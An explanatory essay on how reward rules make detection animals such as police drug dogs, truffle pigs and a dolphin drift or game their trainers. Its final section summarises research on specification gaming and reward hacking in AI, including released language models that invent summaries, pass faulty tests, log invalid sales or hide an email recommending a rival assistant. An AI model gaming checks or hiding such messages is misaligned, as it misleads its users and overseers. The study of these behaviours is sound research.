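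Lit and colleagues removed the odour but kept the handlers' belief that it was there, and the alerts continued. Neither they nor DeChant, Ford and Hall hid real targets in places that handlers believed to be empty. That test would show how many targets a team misses because the handler suspects nothing. For an explosives team, such misses are more dangerous than false alerts.

### What blind training has to include

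To correct the dog in the worked example, the trainer has to change how well the handler's behaviour predicts the target.

Suppose that half of the training sessions are blind, and that a handler who does not know where the samples are never pauses. A pause is still nine times as likely at a target as at a clean place, so the dog is as ready as before to alert when its handler pauses, and it still gives false alerts at 38% of the clean places where this happens. But the absence of a pause is now weaker evidence that a place is clean, so the dog finds 63% of the targets where the handler walks on, up from 31%.

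To reduce those false alerts, handlers sometimes have to be wrong in training. Suppose that in the blind sessions they act on hunches and pause at a fifth of the places, whether or not a target is there. The dog then gets no reward for alerting at the many clean places where they pause, and its false alert rate at such places falls from 38% to about 22%. Blind searches should therefore include some in which the handler wrongly expects a target.

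Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed a certification test for a dog association in the Pacific Northwest. He told NPR that he rolls dice to decide which cars and suitcases will contain drugs, and nobody in the room with the team knows the result. Sometimes several searches in a row have nothing to find. At one event, some new teams failed a series of these empty searches. Helfers thinks the handlers could not accept that there were no drugs, and kept leading their dogs around the car until they saw an alert that wasn't there.

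## Police field records and a dog rewarded for every alert

Police dogs do most of their work on searches that nobody has arranged as a test, and often the only record is a log of alerts and finds. In *United States v. Bentley* (2015), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, had both one dog's figures and the handler's account of how he rewarded the dog. The case is a rare chance to compare a police dog's record with how it was rewarded.

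### Lex and his toy

In October 2010, police stopped Larry Bentley on an Illinois highway after the car he was driving crossed a lane marking. The car belonged to his girlfriend, and he changed his story about where she lived. An officer also noticed a spare tyre on the back seat. Officer Justin Shively brought a drug dog named Lex. Lex alerted, and the officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment. Bentley argued that the alert could not justify the search, because Lex alerted at almost everything.

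Lex alerted 93% of the time when officers called him to sniff the outside of a vehicle, and officers found drugs after 59.5% of his field alerts. Shively testified that he rewarded Lex for every field alert with a "giftee", a rubber hose stuffed with a sock. The head of the company that trained Lex told the court, "I don't like to see that he indicated at that high of a rate." He was less concerned after learning that the local police called Lex only when they already suspected drugs. In April 2012, long after Bentley's arrest, Lex was off duty for two weeks because he failed two simulated vehicle searches. It is unclear from the opinion whether he missed drugs or alerted falsely.

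The judges wrote that rewarding the dog with a toy for every alert "seems like a terrible way to promote accurate detection", and that a dog working for the toy should alert every time. They still upheld the search. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), they had to give the dog's training and certification more weight than its field record. They also thought 59.5% accuracy was good enough by itself, since they had accepted 62% in an earlier case and other appeals courts had accepted 57% and 43%.

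### One hundred vehicles

If officers call Lex to 100 vehicles, he alerts at 93. They find drugs in 59.5% of those, or about 55, and nothing in the other 38. Officers seldom search a car after a dog has ignored it, so nobody knows what was in the remaining seven. Somewhere between 55 and 62 of the 100 vehicles therefore held drugs that a search would have turned up. This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same searches, which may not be true, because the 93% covers vehicle sniffs, while the 59.5% covers field work, which could include buildings or luggage.

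A dog that alerted at all 100 would therefore have been right between 55% and 62% of the time, a range that includes Lex's 59.5%. A dog that picked 93 vehicles at random would have done about as well. An alert from Lex raised the chance of finding drugs from 55% to 59.5% if all seven ignored vehicles were clean, but lowered it if all seven held drugs, so figures like these show almost nothing about how well Lex could smell drugs.

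The court's wording could also mean that 59.5% of all sniffs ended in a find. In that case, 64% of Lex's alerts were correct, and a dog that always alerted would have been correct 60% to 67% of the time, so the conclusion is the same.

To search a car without the driver's consent, police need "probable cause", which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) cites a survey in which 166 federal judges quantified that probability. Their answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%. By that average, police already had probable cause to search the vehicles in the example before Lex sniffed them. If officers choose cars well, a dog that adds no information can still have a record that satisfies a court.

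### Why a dog might alert at nearly every car

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *"Nagging" questions about accuracy of drug sniffing dogs*, a digest of the case, suggests that the reward routine may have produced the 93% alert rate. Three other possible causes probably each played some part.

The trainer's explanation was that officers had already selected the cars. Gunnar Fulmer, a police handler in Washington State, described the same practice to KUNR (2017). He said that dogs mainly confirm what officers suspect and that his unit gets an alert about 99% of the time. Selection raises the alert rate because more of the vehicles contain drugs, and because a dog that has learned how common drugs are should need less evidence before it alerts.

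The alerting rule can be used to estimate roughly how large the effect could be. The table uses the reward values from the earlier worked example, but with an assumed 60% of vehicles containing drugs.

| Dog | Vehicles it alerts at | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, no false alerts rewarded | 77% | 76% |
| Sensitivity 1, no false alerts rewarded | 95% | 62% |
| Sensitivity 2, 18% of false alerts rewarded | 94% | 64% |
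| Alerts at every vehicle | 100% | 60% |
| Lex | 93% | 59.5% |

Selection alone takes a fairly capable dog only to 77%. But a dog with a poor nose reaches 95% without ever getting a toy for a mistake, and its record looks much like that of a better dog whose handler rewards nearly a fifth of its false alerts. These rows depend on the assumed values, and a real dog won't follow the rule exactly. Still, they show that a record like Lex's can come from either a bad reward rule or weak discrimination, and an observer can't tell which from the percentages.

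Residual odour may also explain some alerts after which officers find no drugs. In *Harris* a dog named Aldo alerted twice at the same truck's door handle, and neither search turned up any drug he had learned to find. His handler thought the driver, who admitted making and using methamphetamine, had left the smell there. The justices accepted that such an alert is correct, since a dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug". A correct alert can also look like a mistake in the record if officers miss the drugs. Lex alerted correctly to Bentley's cocaine, but it was in a hidden compartment that a less thorough search might have missed.

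Lex ignored seven of the 100 vehicles, which limits how much these two explanations can account for. If he had alerted at only 10% of the vehicles without drug odour, he would have given fewer than one false alert, because he passed over at most seven such vehicles. At least 37 of his 38 unconfirmed alerts would then have been correct, and at least 92 of the 100 vehicles would have smelled of drugs. That is possible where officers choose cars carefully and many drivers use drugs, but it seems unlikely. If half of the unconfirmed alerts were correct, Lex still alerted at 73% or more of the odourless vehicles. His readiness to alert was probably very high, whatever the cause.

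### Other police dogs

Records from other forces usually contain even less. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites a Chicago Tribune survey of suburban police from 2007 to 2009, in which officers found contraband after 44% of alerts. Erowid reports that the New South Wales Ombudsman in Australia reviewed more than 10,000 alerts and found that 26% of the resulting searches turned up illegal drugs. Both figures leave out sniffs that ended without an alert.

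The Australian dogs were not necessarily worse than Lex, because how often officers find drugs after an alert depends at least as much on whom the dog sniffs as on the dog's ability. New South Wales had passed a law allowing police to use the dogs generally, without first suspecting a particular person. If one person in fifty in a crowd carries drugs, and a dog alerts to 90% of the carriers and 5% of everyone else, only 27% of its alerts would be correct. That dog would still be far better than Lex at telling people with drugs from people without.

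James (2021), in *The Police Dog Who Cried Drugs at Every Traffic Stop*, describes Karma, a police dog in the small town of Republic, Washington. According to public records, Karma alerted at every vehicle he sniffed at the roadside. Officers found drugs in 29% of these vehicles, and drugs or drug paraphernalia in 64%. After the article appeared, Karma's handler, Loren Culp, released further records that lowered the alert rate to 87%, though at least 50 of those records gave no details of the cars. James writes for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents people whose property police have seized, so he is not a neutral source.

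Karma also got his toy for unverified alerts. At one stop he sat down beside a car belonging to Wendy Farris, and Culp immediately let him chew the toy. A later search found cash but nothing illegal. Culp had paused and pointed at a rear panel just before Karma sat, which could explain the alert.

Culp reported that Karma passed his training in 2018 and 2019 with "zero misses", a result that a dog alerting at everything would also get. Mary Cablk, a researcher who studies narcotics detection, regards perfect scores as a warning that the training is too easy or the records are bad.

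### Why the Supreme Court prefers controlled tests

In *Harris* the Florida Supreme Court had ruled that police must always produce a dog's field record, including alerts that led to nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that officers usually never learn when a dog misses drugs in a car, and that an alert may be correct even if officers find nothing. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* went further, arguing that controlled testing is the only valid way to evaluate a dog and that a field alert with no find is merely unconfirmed.

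This correctly describes what a field log lacks, as the 100-vehicle example shows. But a dog whose alerts have become unreliable on the roadside may still be careful in the training yard, so a controlled test can measure its false alerts there accurately without showing how often it alerts falsely on the roadside.

Training and field records may both contain little, as Aldo's did. His monthly training logs recorded that he always found the hidden drugs and earned "satisfactory", the higher of two grades, every day. His handler, who left drugs out of some training vehicles, described his performance as "really good". The handler kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could have used them to work out how often Aldo alerted or whether that rate was rising.

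A certification test can also be too short to catch a dog that alerts too readily. *Such Good Boys* (2024), a law review note, describes the National Police Canine Association's test, which has a 75% pass mark. Officials plant drugs among three rooms and four vehicles, and the dog must make two finds indoors and two in vehicles. That appears to leave one room and two vehicles clean. A dog that alerts falsely at a quarter of clean places would have a 42% chance of making no false alerts at those three. The note also lists "improper rewarding" among the things that can change a dog's behaviour after training.

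The Supreme Court trusted police departments to guard against such problems, because only accurate dogs let officers find drugs without wasting time or taking needless risks. In an opinion piece, Sheth and James (2020) argue that police have the opposite incentive, since officers win recognition through arrests, arrests begin with searches, and every alert permits a search that the officer might otherwise have no right to make. Neither side offers measurements. If Sheth and James are right, handlers have little reason to withhold the toy from a dog that alerts too often.

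Under *Harris*, a defendant can challenge the quality of a dog's training and tests, and a judge may consider its field history. But *Testing the Constitution* (2015) faults the Court for overlooking an important body of empirical evidence. Loriggio (2026), in *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume*, reports that the law professor Sara Gordon takes a similar view of how Canadian courts treat sniffer dogs.

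Courts decided two appeals in 2026 on questions other than reward. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Jose Gabriel Duran Garcia* (2026), a dog named Kaos sniffed the luggage hold of a bus in South Carolina but never gave his trained alert, which was to sit. His handler called an alert based on his breathing, walking speed and tail, and officers found cocaine. Kaos had scored 100% in training and alerted on 14 of 19 field deployments, a sample so small that his long-run alert rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The judges upheld the search but added that the trial court could properly have found the alert unreliable. They did not discuss how the handler rewarded Kaos. The Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Pendleton* (2026) concerned a dog that touched a car with its nose. Three years earlier, in the same case, the court had upheld an order making the state hand over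 material on the dog's past performance, so defence lawyers can sometimes get the data that a study of drift would need.

### Working dogs tested against the truth

Entomologists have checked bed-bug dogs' alerts against independent evidence, which nobody could do with Lex's log. Cooper, Wang and Singh (2014), in *Accuracy of Trained Canines for Detecting Bed Bugs*, tested 11 commercial teams in occupied apartments in New Jersey. In two of their three experiments on natural infestations, they first established which apartments had bugs by leaving an average of 28 traps in each, usually for two weeks, and searching by eye where the traps caught nothing. They searched again wherever a dog alerted unexpectedly. In the first experiment, the housing authority hired the firms as an ordinary customer would, and the teams did not know that researchers were evaluating them.

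On average, the teams found 44% of the infested apartments (range 10% to 100%) and gave false alerts in 15% of the uninfested ones (range 0% to 57%). The firms had claimed or implied that they were at least 95% accurate. Neither experience nor certification was significantly related to how many infestations a team found, although 11 teams are too few to rule out a link. Teams tested on more than one day varied considerably from day to day.

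Teams that found more infestations also gave more false alerts, which suggests that they differed mainly in their readiness to alert rather than in their sensitivity. In signal detection terms, the average hit and false alert rates give a d' of about 0.9 and a criterion of about +0.6. The typical team was poor at telling infested apartments from clean ones and tended not to alert.

In the first experiment, 22 of the 48 apartments had bed bugs, so targets were nearly as common as in the vehicles that Lex sniffed. Yet the bed bug dogs gave false alerts in about 15% of the clean apartments, whereas Lex alerted at no less than 84% of the vehicles in which officers found, or would have found, nothing. Years of paid work evidently don't make every dog alert everywhere. The comparison can't show that reward rules made the difference, because Cooper and colleagues' list of rewards, food for nine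 teams and play for the other two, doesn't show when the handlers gave them. One handler looked for bugs after every alert, which took much longer but would have made it possible to reward the dog only when there were bugs.

Pfiester, Koehler and Pereira (2008) ran an earlier controlled trial, reported in *Ability of Bed Bug-Detecting Canines to Locate Live Bed Bugs*. They hid live bugs in hotel rooms, and the dogs were 98% accurate. Cooper and colleagues point out that a highly skilled trainer supplied the dogs and carried out the inspections himself, so the gap between 98% and 44% reflects better teams as well as easier conditions. The gap is still a strong reason not to predict performance in the field from a good score in a controlled setting.

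A recent study of explosives dogs, by contrast, gives some support to the Supreme Court's view. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 teams at three sites in the United States. The teams did the searches that the American certification standard requires and more realistic ones, such as piled luggage and people carrying bags. No team would have passed the certification, but performance was similar on both kinds of search. However, the handlers knew throughout that they were being evaluated, so the study compares two kinds of test rather than a test with ordinary work.

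### How to find out whether the toy was to blame

The *Bentley* figures are single percentages, so they cannot show drift, which is a change over time. A year-by-year log would show whether Lex alerted at 93% of vehicles from the start or rose to that rate. A rise would fit drift, but it would also fit officers becoming more selective about which cars they called him to.

Covert blank trials would remove that ambiguity. A supervisor could send Shively and Lex to a car that had never carried drugs, with a colleague playing a nervous driver. Residual odour or a badly searched compartment could not then explain an alert. If Lex alerted at most of these cars but performed well in the training yard, he would have learned that the two places have different rules. If he did badly in both, weak discrimination or poor training would be a likelier cause. If some trials used a driver who gave Shively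 no reason for suspicion, they would also show how often his suspicions, rather than the smell, had set off the alert.

Someone would have to change the reward to link it to the alert rate. Shively could stop giving the giftee for unchecked alerts and hide known positives so that Lex still earned it at work. If Lex's alert rate on similarly chosen vehicles dropped, and rose again when the old rule returned, the toy would be the obvious explanation. The unit would need about 110 vehicles under each rule to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 93% to 80%. Lex would also have to keep finding drugs while alerting less often at blank cars, because extinction alone would reduce alerts too.

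A large force could instead assign its dogs at random to the two reward rules and switch each dog to the other rule halfway through. The same officers would choose the cars for both groups, so their choices would affect both equally. The switch matters because dogs under identical rules can differ as widely as they did in the free-food experiment, and one dog like Lex could determine the result in a small group.

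## Truffle pigs, a dolphin and other reported cases

Lex got his toy whether or not a car held drugs, but a truffle pig gains nothing by digging where there is no truffle. The keeper's difficulty is that the pig wants to eat the truffles it finds. The evidence on this conflict comes from cookery books, small chemical studies, Italian law and trainers' recollections rather than controlled trials, and it contradicts several popular claims.

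### A pig that wants the find

Truffles are the fruiting bodies of fungi that live among tree roots. They ripen underground, so they need animals to dig them up. Splivallo, Ottonello and colleagues (2011), in *Truffle volatiles*, describe the scent as a cue that lets mammals and insects find truffles and spread their spores. Piattoni (2014), in *Viability and morphology of Tuber aestivum spores after passage through the gut*, found that spores of the summer truffle survived a pig's gut and then colonised oak roots more readily than untreated spores. The fungus may well benefit when a pig eats a truffle, although the hunter loses it.

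In the alerting rule, the truffle is the pig's reward. Digging in bare ground never earns a reward, so u is zero without any effort by the keeper, and the pig's digging should stay accurate. But a keeper who takes every truffle also removes the reward for correct digs. With the numbers from the worked example, a pig allowed to eat one in three of its finds would dig at only 38% of the truffles it passed. A real pig might persist more than that, because pigs root for food so readily.

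Popular accounts describe several ways of getting the truffle away from the pig. A leash lets the keeper pull the pig back once it starts to root, and a muzzle stops it eating, but neither gives the pig a reason to keep looking. Swapping the truffle for other food does, and it is a verified reward because the keeper can see the truffle before handing over the food. The swap works only if the keeper gets to the hole in time and the pig likes the substitute about as much as the truffle.

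### Platina's sow

Helttula (1996), in *Truffles in Ancient Greece and Rome*, found no ancient source that mentions pigs in connection with truffles, although truffle pigs are often traced back to ancient Rome. The only possible link she found was a modern scholar's suggestion that a Greek word for truffle meant "food for swine". The first description of truffle pigs she cites is in a treatise on food from the 1470s by the Italian humanist Bartolomeo Sacchi, who wrote as Platina. He took most of his truffle chapter from the Roman author Pliny but added the pigs, which were sows from Norcia, a town in Umbria.

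Peterson (2002), in *A Bit of Truffle History*, quotes the passage in English. Platina admired the Norcian sow because she finds truffles easily and "sets them down unharmed when her ear is touched by the farmer". In this earliest account, then, a farmer gets the truffle back from the pig, apparently by training. Peterson's quotation, which omits part of the passage, includes no mention of a muzzle or of what the sow got in exchange. Nor is one sentence enough to establish how many sows did this, or whether Platina had ever watched one.

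### What the pig smells

For a time, researchers had reason to think that a mating scent, rather than food, might draw pigs to truffles. Claus, Hoppen and Karg (1981), in *The secret of truffles*, found that fresh truffles contained androstenol, a musky steroid that boars release in their saliva before mating and whose smell prompts a sow to stand still for the boar. The level was roughly 40 to 60 billionths of a gram per gram, about twice that in a boar's blood plasma. The researchers suggested that this might explain why pigs are so keen to find truffles. The idea was more appealing because hunters usually used sows.

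However, the researchers tested truffles, not pigs. Their samples were one canned sample, some fresh black truffles from Périgord and some fresh white ones from a gourmet restaurant. Their measurements show that truffles contain androstenol, but a pig may find them by some other smell.

According to Cotton's *Dimethylsulphide* (2005), the French chemist Thierry Talou later tested the mating explanation on pigs. He made a synthetic truffle aroma without androstenol, then buried the aroma, real truffles and androstenol in separate places. The pigs ignored the androstenol and went to the real truffles and the synthetic aroma. This is good evidence against the mating explanation, although Cotton does not report how many pigs took part. It doesn't show which compound attracted the pigs, because the synthetic aroma was a mixture.

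The case for dimethyl sulphide, a sulphur compound that also gives cooked cabbage its smell, comes mainly from dogs. Talou's team reported in 1990 that truffle dogs recognised only this compound out of eight substances. Epping, Bliesener and colleagues (2022), in *Marker Substances in the Aroma of Truffles*, doubted the result because the 1990 paper didn't state how many dogs took part, the concentration seemed far too high, and the team had tested no other sulphur compound.

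Epping and colleagues posted 13 samples to each of 19 truffle farmers in Spain, the United States and Germany. The farmers put each sample on a sponge, buried it about five centimetres deep, led their dog past and noted whether it reported a truffle. Sixteen of the 19 dogs picked out dimethyl sulphide, and 16 picked out the closely related dimethyl disulphide. Between six and 13 dogs picked out each of the other single compounds.

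Six dogs also reported a truffle where the sponge held only odourless oil. If those six count as false alerts, the dogs' sensitivity to dimethyl sulphide was about 1.5, with a criterion of −0.3, so as a group they leaned towards alerting. The farmers knew where the holes were because they had dug them, and Epping and colleagues suspect that some dogs followed their owner's track or scent. Freshly turned soil could also have led dogs to the holes. The test supports the idea that dogs respond partly to dimethyl sulphide, but handler cues could have inflated every figure. The farmers also worked through the samples in the same order, so practice could have improved the results for the later ones.

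### Why hunters changed to dogs

Truffle hunters used both pigs and dogs for a long time. They were using dogs as early as the seventeenth century, according to Horton in *This is how dogs learn to hunt for truffles*, and Epping and colleagues write that a few hunters still use pigs. Cotton writes that hunters switched to dogs because dogs are easier to transport and less likely to eat the truffles. A dog can also mark the spot so that a person can dig with a small spade.

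A hunter who uses a dog instead of a pig loses the pig's natural motivation to find truffles. Epping and colleagues describe dogs as having no natural appetite for truffles, so a trainer has to teach them to want truffles. Training begins soon after birth and lasts at least a year. The puppy first learns to treat a truffle as a toy, then to catch it, then to find it by smell in tall grass, and finally to search for it in the ground.

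Dogs and pigs differ in their appetite for truffles only by degree. Carluccio and Carluccio (1997), in *Tartufo nero di Norcia or Invernale, Tuber melanosporum*, write that hunters reward their dogs with biscuits to stop them eating the truffles, so some dogs will eat them. Keepers made the same kind of swap with pigs, but it is probably easier with dogs because they want the truffles less.

However, a dog can get a biscuit for a mistaken alert, whereas it gets nothing from an empty hole. A hunter who gave a biscuit every time the dog scratched would risk alert drift. Truffle hunting mostly avoids this because the hunter can dig and check within a minute or two.

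### What the Italian law requires

Italy's 1985 truffle law in effect excludes pigs from most truffle hunting. Regione Siciliana's *Legge Nazionale 752 1985* (1985) requires everyone who searches to use a trained dog, and to dig only where the dog began, with a special small spade. Hunters must also carry a photo card, which new hunters get by passing an exam. The copy published by Regione Marche (1985) includes an exemption for people who collect truffles on their own land, so the national rule on dogs does not apply to them there.

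Some popular accounts attribute the rule to pigs eating the truffles, and others to their rooting, which can damage the mycelium, the network of fungal threads that produces truffles. The search rule doesn't mention pigs or give a reason, but its wording fits the second explanation better. It restricts where people may dig and with what tool, which protects the soil but doesn't stop pigs from eating truffles. Regione Lazio (1988) regulated digging in more detail, allowing a hole only after a dog has located a truffle. It also limits each collector to two dogs and a puppy.

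When a pig eats a truffle, the loss falls on its owner, who has every reason to prevent it without a law, but a pig that tears up a wood harms the landowner and the next season's hunters. Hunters may therefore have chosen dogs largely because pigs eat truffles, while legislators had more reason to worry about damage to the ground. This is an inference from the text and from who bears each loss, and it could be checked against the parliamentary debates.

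One popular account dates the ban to 1835. That is presumably a misprint for 1985, since there was no unified Italian state until 1861.

### Pigs that stopped banking their coins

A pig may also lose the reward because of how it handles food-related objects. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had used rewards to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where the training broke down.

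In one display, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and drop them in, usually earning food after four or five coins. Pigs learned this quickly and at first trotted back and forth with the coins. After some weeks or months, "pig after pig" began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and did not earn enough to eat in a day. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

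A raccoon had learned to put one coin in a box, but when it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again, sometimes for minutes, although it got no food for doing so. In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide for a customer to take. About a fifth of the birds began dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor instead. The Brelands also mention porpoises and whales that swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to work with.

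They called this "instinctive drift". In their view, an animal with a strong natural way of handling food will slide back into it if the trained task is similar enough, even when this delays or prevents the reward. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their food, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. Instinctive drift differs from alert drift, despite the similar name. The Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting, so rewarding them more carefully would not have cured the habit.

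The Brelands presented their cases as a "clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". In an interview published by CattleDog Publishing, *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that many psychologists and biologists welcomed the paper, but some behaviour analysts thought the couple had deserted the field. B. F. Skinner, whose work on reward they had built on, at first thought so too.

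Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) read the cases as closer to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly comes before food starts to trigger the same behaviour as food. A pig would then start to root at a coin that is always followed by food. This explains why the trouble took weeks to appear and why hunger made it worse, since a hungrier pig responds more strongly to anything linked with food. On this reading, learning theory still covers the failure, but through a different part of the theory from the one the Brelands were relying on.

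Either explanation suggests a risk for truffle hunting with pigs. A pig trained to find a truffle, leave it alone and wait for maize has to hold back the rooting that its training keeps linking to food. Its restraint might weaken over a season, as the Brelands' pigs got worse at carrying coins. Platina's sow evidently did put the truffle down, but he did not record how long she kept doing so. Trainers who choose an alert that resembles the animal's normal searching, such as the scratching of APOPO's rats, probably have less of this trouble.

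### Kelly's litter

The dolphin Kelly is the best-known case of an animal exploiting the way its trainers counted. Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* gives the fullest account, based largely on the recollections of the trainer Tim Hoffland. Visitors to the Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi, dropped things into the pool, and the dolphins earned fish for bringing them to a trainer. A large piece of litter earned as much fish as a small one. When Kelly found litter and no trainer was nearby, she put it under a rock at the bottom and later brought small pieces to the trainers whenever she saw them.

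In popular versions of the story, the dolphin tears a sheet of paper into scraps and hands them over one by one. If every piece earns the same amount of fish, she gets ten times as much for a sheet torn into ten scraps as for a whole one, and the pool ends up no cleaner. Now I Know's *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish* adds that the dolphins were rewarded for removing birds that had flown into their tanks. Eveleth describes small pieces but does not mention tearing or birds.

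The retellings also differ on the location, and many put Kelly at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies, another Mississippi facility, instead of the oceanarium. The institute's name probably entered the story through Hoffland, who was director of training at Marine Life, and Moby Solangi, who was its president. *Is Enrichment Always Enriching and How Would You Know* (Lyn, Bahe and colleagues, 2020) lists the institute as the affiliation of both Hoffland and a Mobashir Solangi, presumably the same man.

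Eveleth does not date the hoarding. If Hoffland saw it himself, as his account implies, it happened between 1991, when he joined Marine Life, and August 2005, when Hurricane Katrina wrecked the oceanarium. He spoke to Eveleth more than ten years after Kelly had left for the Bahamas.

According to Hoffland, the trainers saw Kelly waiting at the side of the pool with an object in her mouth. They noticed that, while the other dolphins looked around for litter, she often went straight to the bottom, "like she knew exactly where they were". When they later drained the pool to replace some glass, they found a pile of litter under the rocks. Eveleth quotes nobody who saw Kelly hide anything, so the rest of the story, including who put the pile there, is inference. Litter could also have drifted under the rocks, and a dolphin that found some there once would have good reason to look again.

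Eveleth suggests that Kelly was planning ahead, putting off a reward to get more later, and that she knew to hide the scheme from her trainers. Eveleth's own account supports a simpler explanation. Kelly stored litter when no trainer was there to reward her, so she gave up no fish by storing it. Saving part of a large item while a trainer waited would be better evidence of planning, though rewards could teach that too. If a piece happened to tear off and Kelly got a full fish for it, then another for the rest, she would soon learn to bring pieces. Ted Turner, who oversees the dolphins at Kelly's later home in the Bahamas, would explain all her behavior by which actions had been rewarded.

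On either reading the litter was real, so checking each piece before rewarding her would not have stopped her. The trainers wanted a clean pool but rewarded the number of deliveries, and one dolphin found a way to increase deliveries without making the pool cleaner. AI researchers cite cases like this one as examples of specification gaming. Rewarding by size would have removed the advantage of small pieces, but a dolphin could still have stored litter until a trainer came by. Rewarding the dolphins at intervals when the pool was clean would have removed both advantages, but the reward would no longer have followed closely on anything a dolphin did.

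### From one dolphin to a rate

If Hoffland's account is accurate, one dolphin shows that an animal can learn to do this when it gets the same reward for every piece. It doesn't show how likely this is. Marine Life had 14 dolphins when Katrina struck, and Kelly was the only one to hoard. Those 14 are not a fair sample, because people retell the story of a dolphin that hoarded litter and have no reason to tell one about a pool where the dolphins handed it in. Even in a fair sample, one case in 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%.

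The Brelands came closer to giving a failure rate because they trained many animals on the same task. They reported that a fifth of chickens failed with the capsules, which is more useful to a trainer than stories about one raccoon. However, they gave no figure for the pigs, and they picked their examples "more or less at random" from a great many failures without listing the successful displays.

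The trainers would have needed an experiment to find out why Kelly hoarded litter. They could have dropped marked litter into the pool, filmed where it went, and alternated between rewarding her for each piece and rewarding her by size, for several weeks at a time. If Kelly had brought in whole items when rewarded by size and scraps when rewarded by the piece, the reward rule would be the obvious cause. If she had delivered scraps under both rules, there would have to be another explanation, such as large pieces being awkward to carry.

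## How far the animal cases match specification gaming in AI

Kelly's trainers wanted a clean pool but rewarded her for each delivery of litter. Software that learns from rewards can exploit the same kind of gap between what people want and what they reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), written for the AI laboratory DeepMind, drew on a list of about 60 examples of this behavior. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

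Many of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward in these cases, because the learning method worked as intended. Alert drift is similar, since the dog can still smell the target and the fault lies in the handler's rule for giving rewards.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. They show that stand-in rewards usually fail this standard, even when designers make them narrower. Rewarding a dog for every alert certainly fails it. The careful dog in the worked example alerts at 144 of a thousand places, and half of its alerts are correct. If it alerted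 everywhere, it would get 1,000 toys and make 28 more finds and 828 more false alerts.

### Gaming in recent language models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured gaming in language models that developers had already released. Most were reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem before answering. The researchers counted an action as gaming if it scored highly and was not what the developers or users intended. They built eight settings with loopholes:

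| Setting | How a model could score well without doing the job |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Share the feedback link less often with rude customers |
| Data entry | Invent a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a better assistant |
| Sales | Log invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Coding (easy and hard problems) | Pass every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
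| Multiple choice, wrong answer favoured | Pick the wrong answer that the grader will score highly |
| Multiple choice, bad action rewarded | Pick a harmful action that earns a high reward |

Every leading model gamed some of the time in most of the settings. Averaged across models, gaming rates were highest for easy coding problems, sales and the multiple-choice questions with a favoured wrong answer. Grok 4 gamed most overall, and the two Claude models least.

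The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later version gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would become 13% to 27%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because much of the training had involved coding. Developers call this training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" because a program can check each answer. But incorrect code can pass a faulty or incomplete test and earn the model a reward, so the rewards are not always verified in the sense used for dogs.

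The sales result may overstate the problem, because the standard instructions made the quota the top priority and told the model only to "avoid" discounts over 10%. When the researchers told models never to log invalid sales, gaming in that setting fell almost to zero. Settings built around a loophole also cannot show how often gaming occurs in ordinary work. According to the post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 tried some form of gaming in between 1% and 2% of its attempts at two sets of tasks. Most of the models in both studies came out in 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

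*Clever Hans-ing Moral Puppyslugs* (2025), a blog post, makes a more basic objection to research on AI misconduct. It suggests that researchers may cue chatbots much as von Osten cued his horse, Clever Hans. The researchers don't have to say what they hope to see, because training has shaped the chatbots to produce what people usually want to hear in a given situation.

As a partial safeguard, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues scored each model in the email setting by how much more often it hid a message recommending a new email assistant than one recommending a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. A model that ignored all such messages would score zero. Models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but they may sometimes have recognised one without saying so.

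### Comparisons already in print

Several writers have compared machine learning with animal behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders (2024)* describes how "Clever Hans" became a name for models that rely on unintended cues in their training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks (2020)* recounts an experiment in which rats, which see colour poorly, seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

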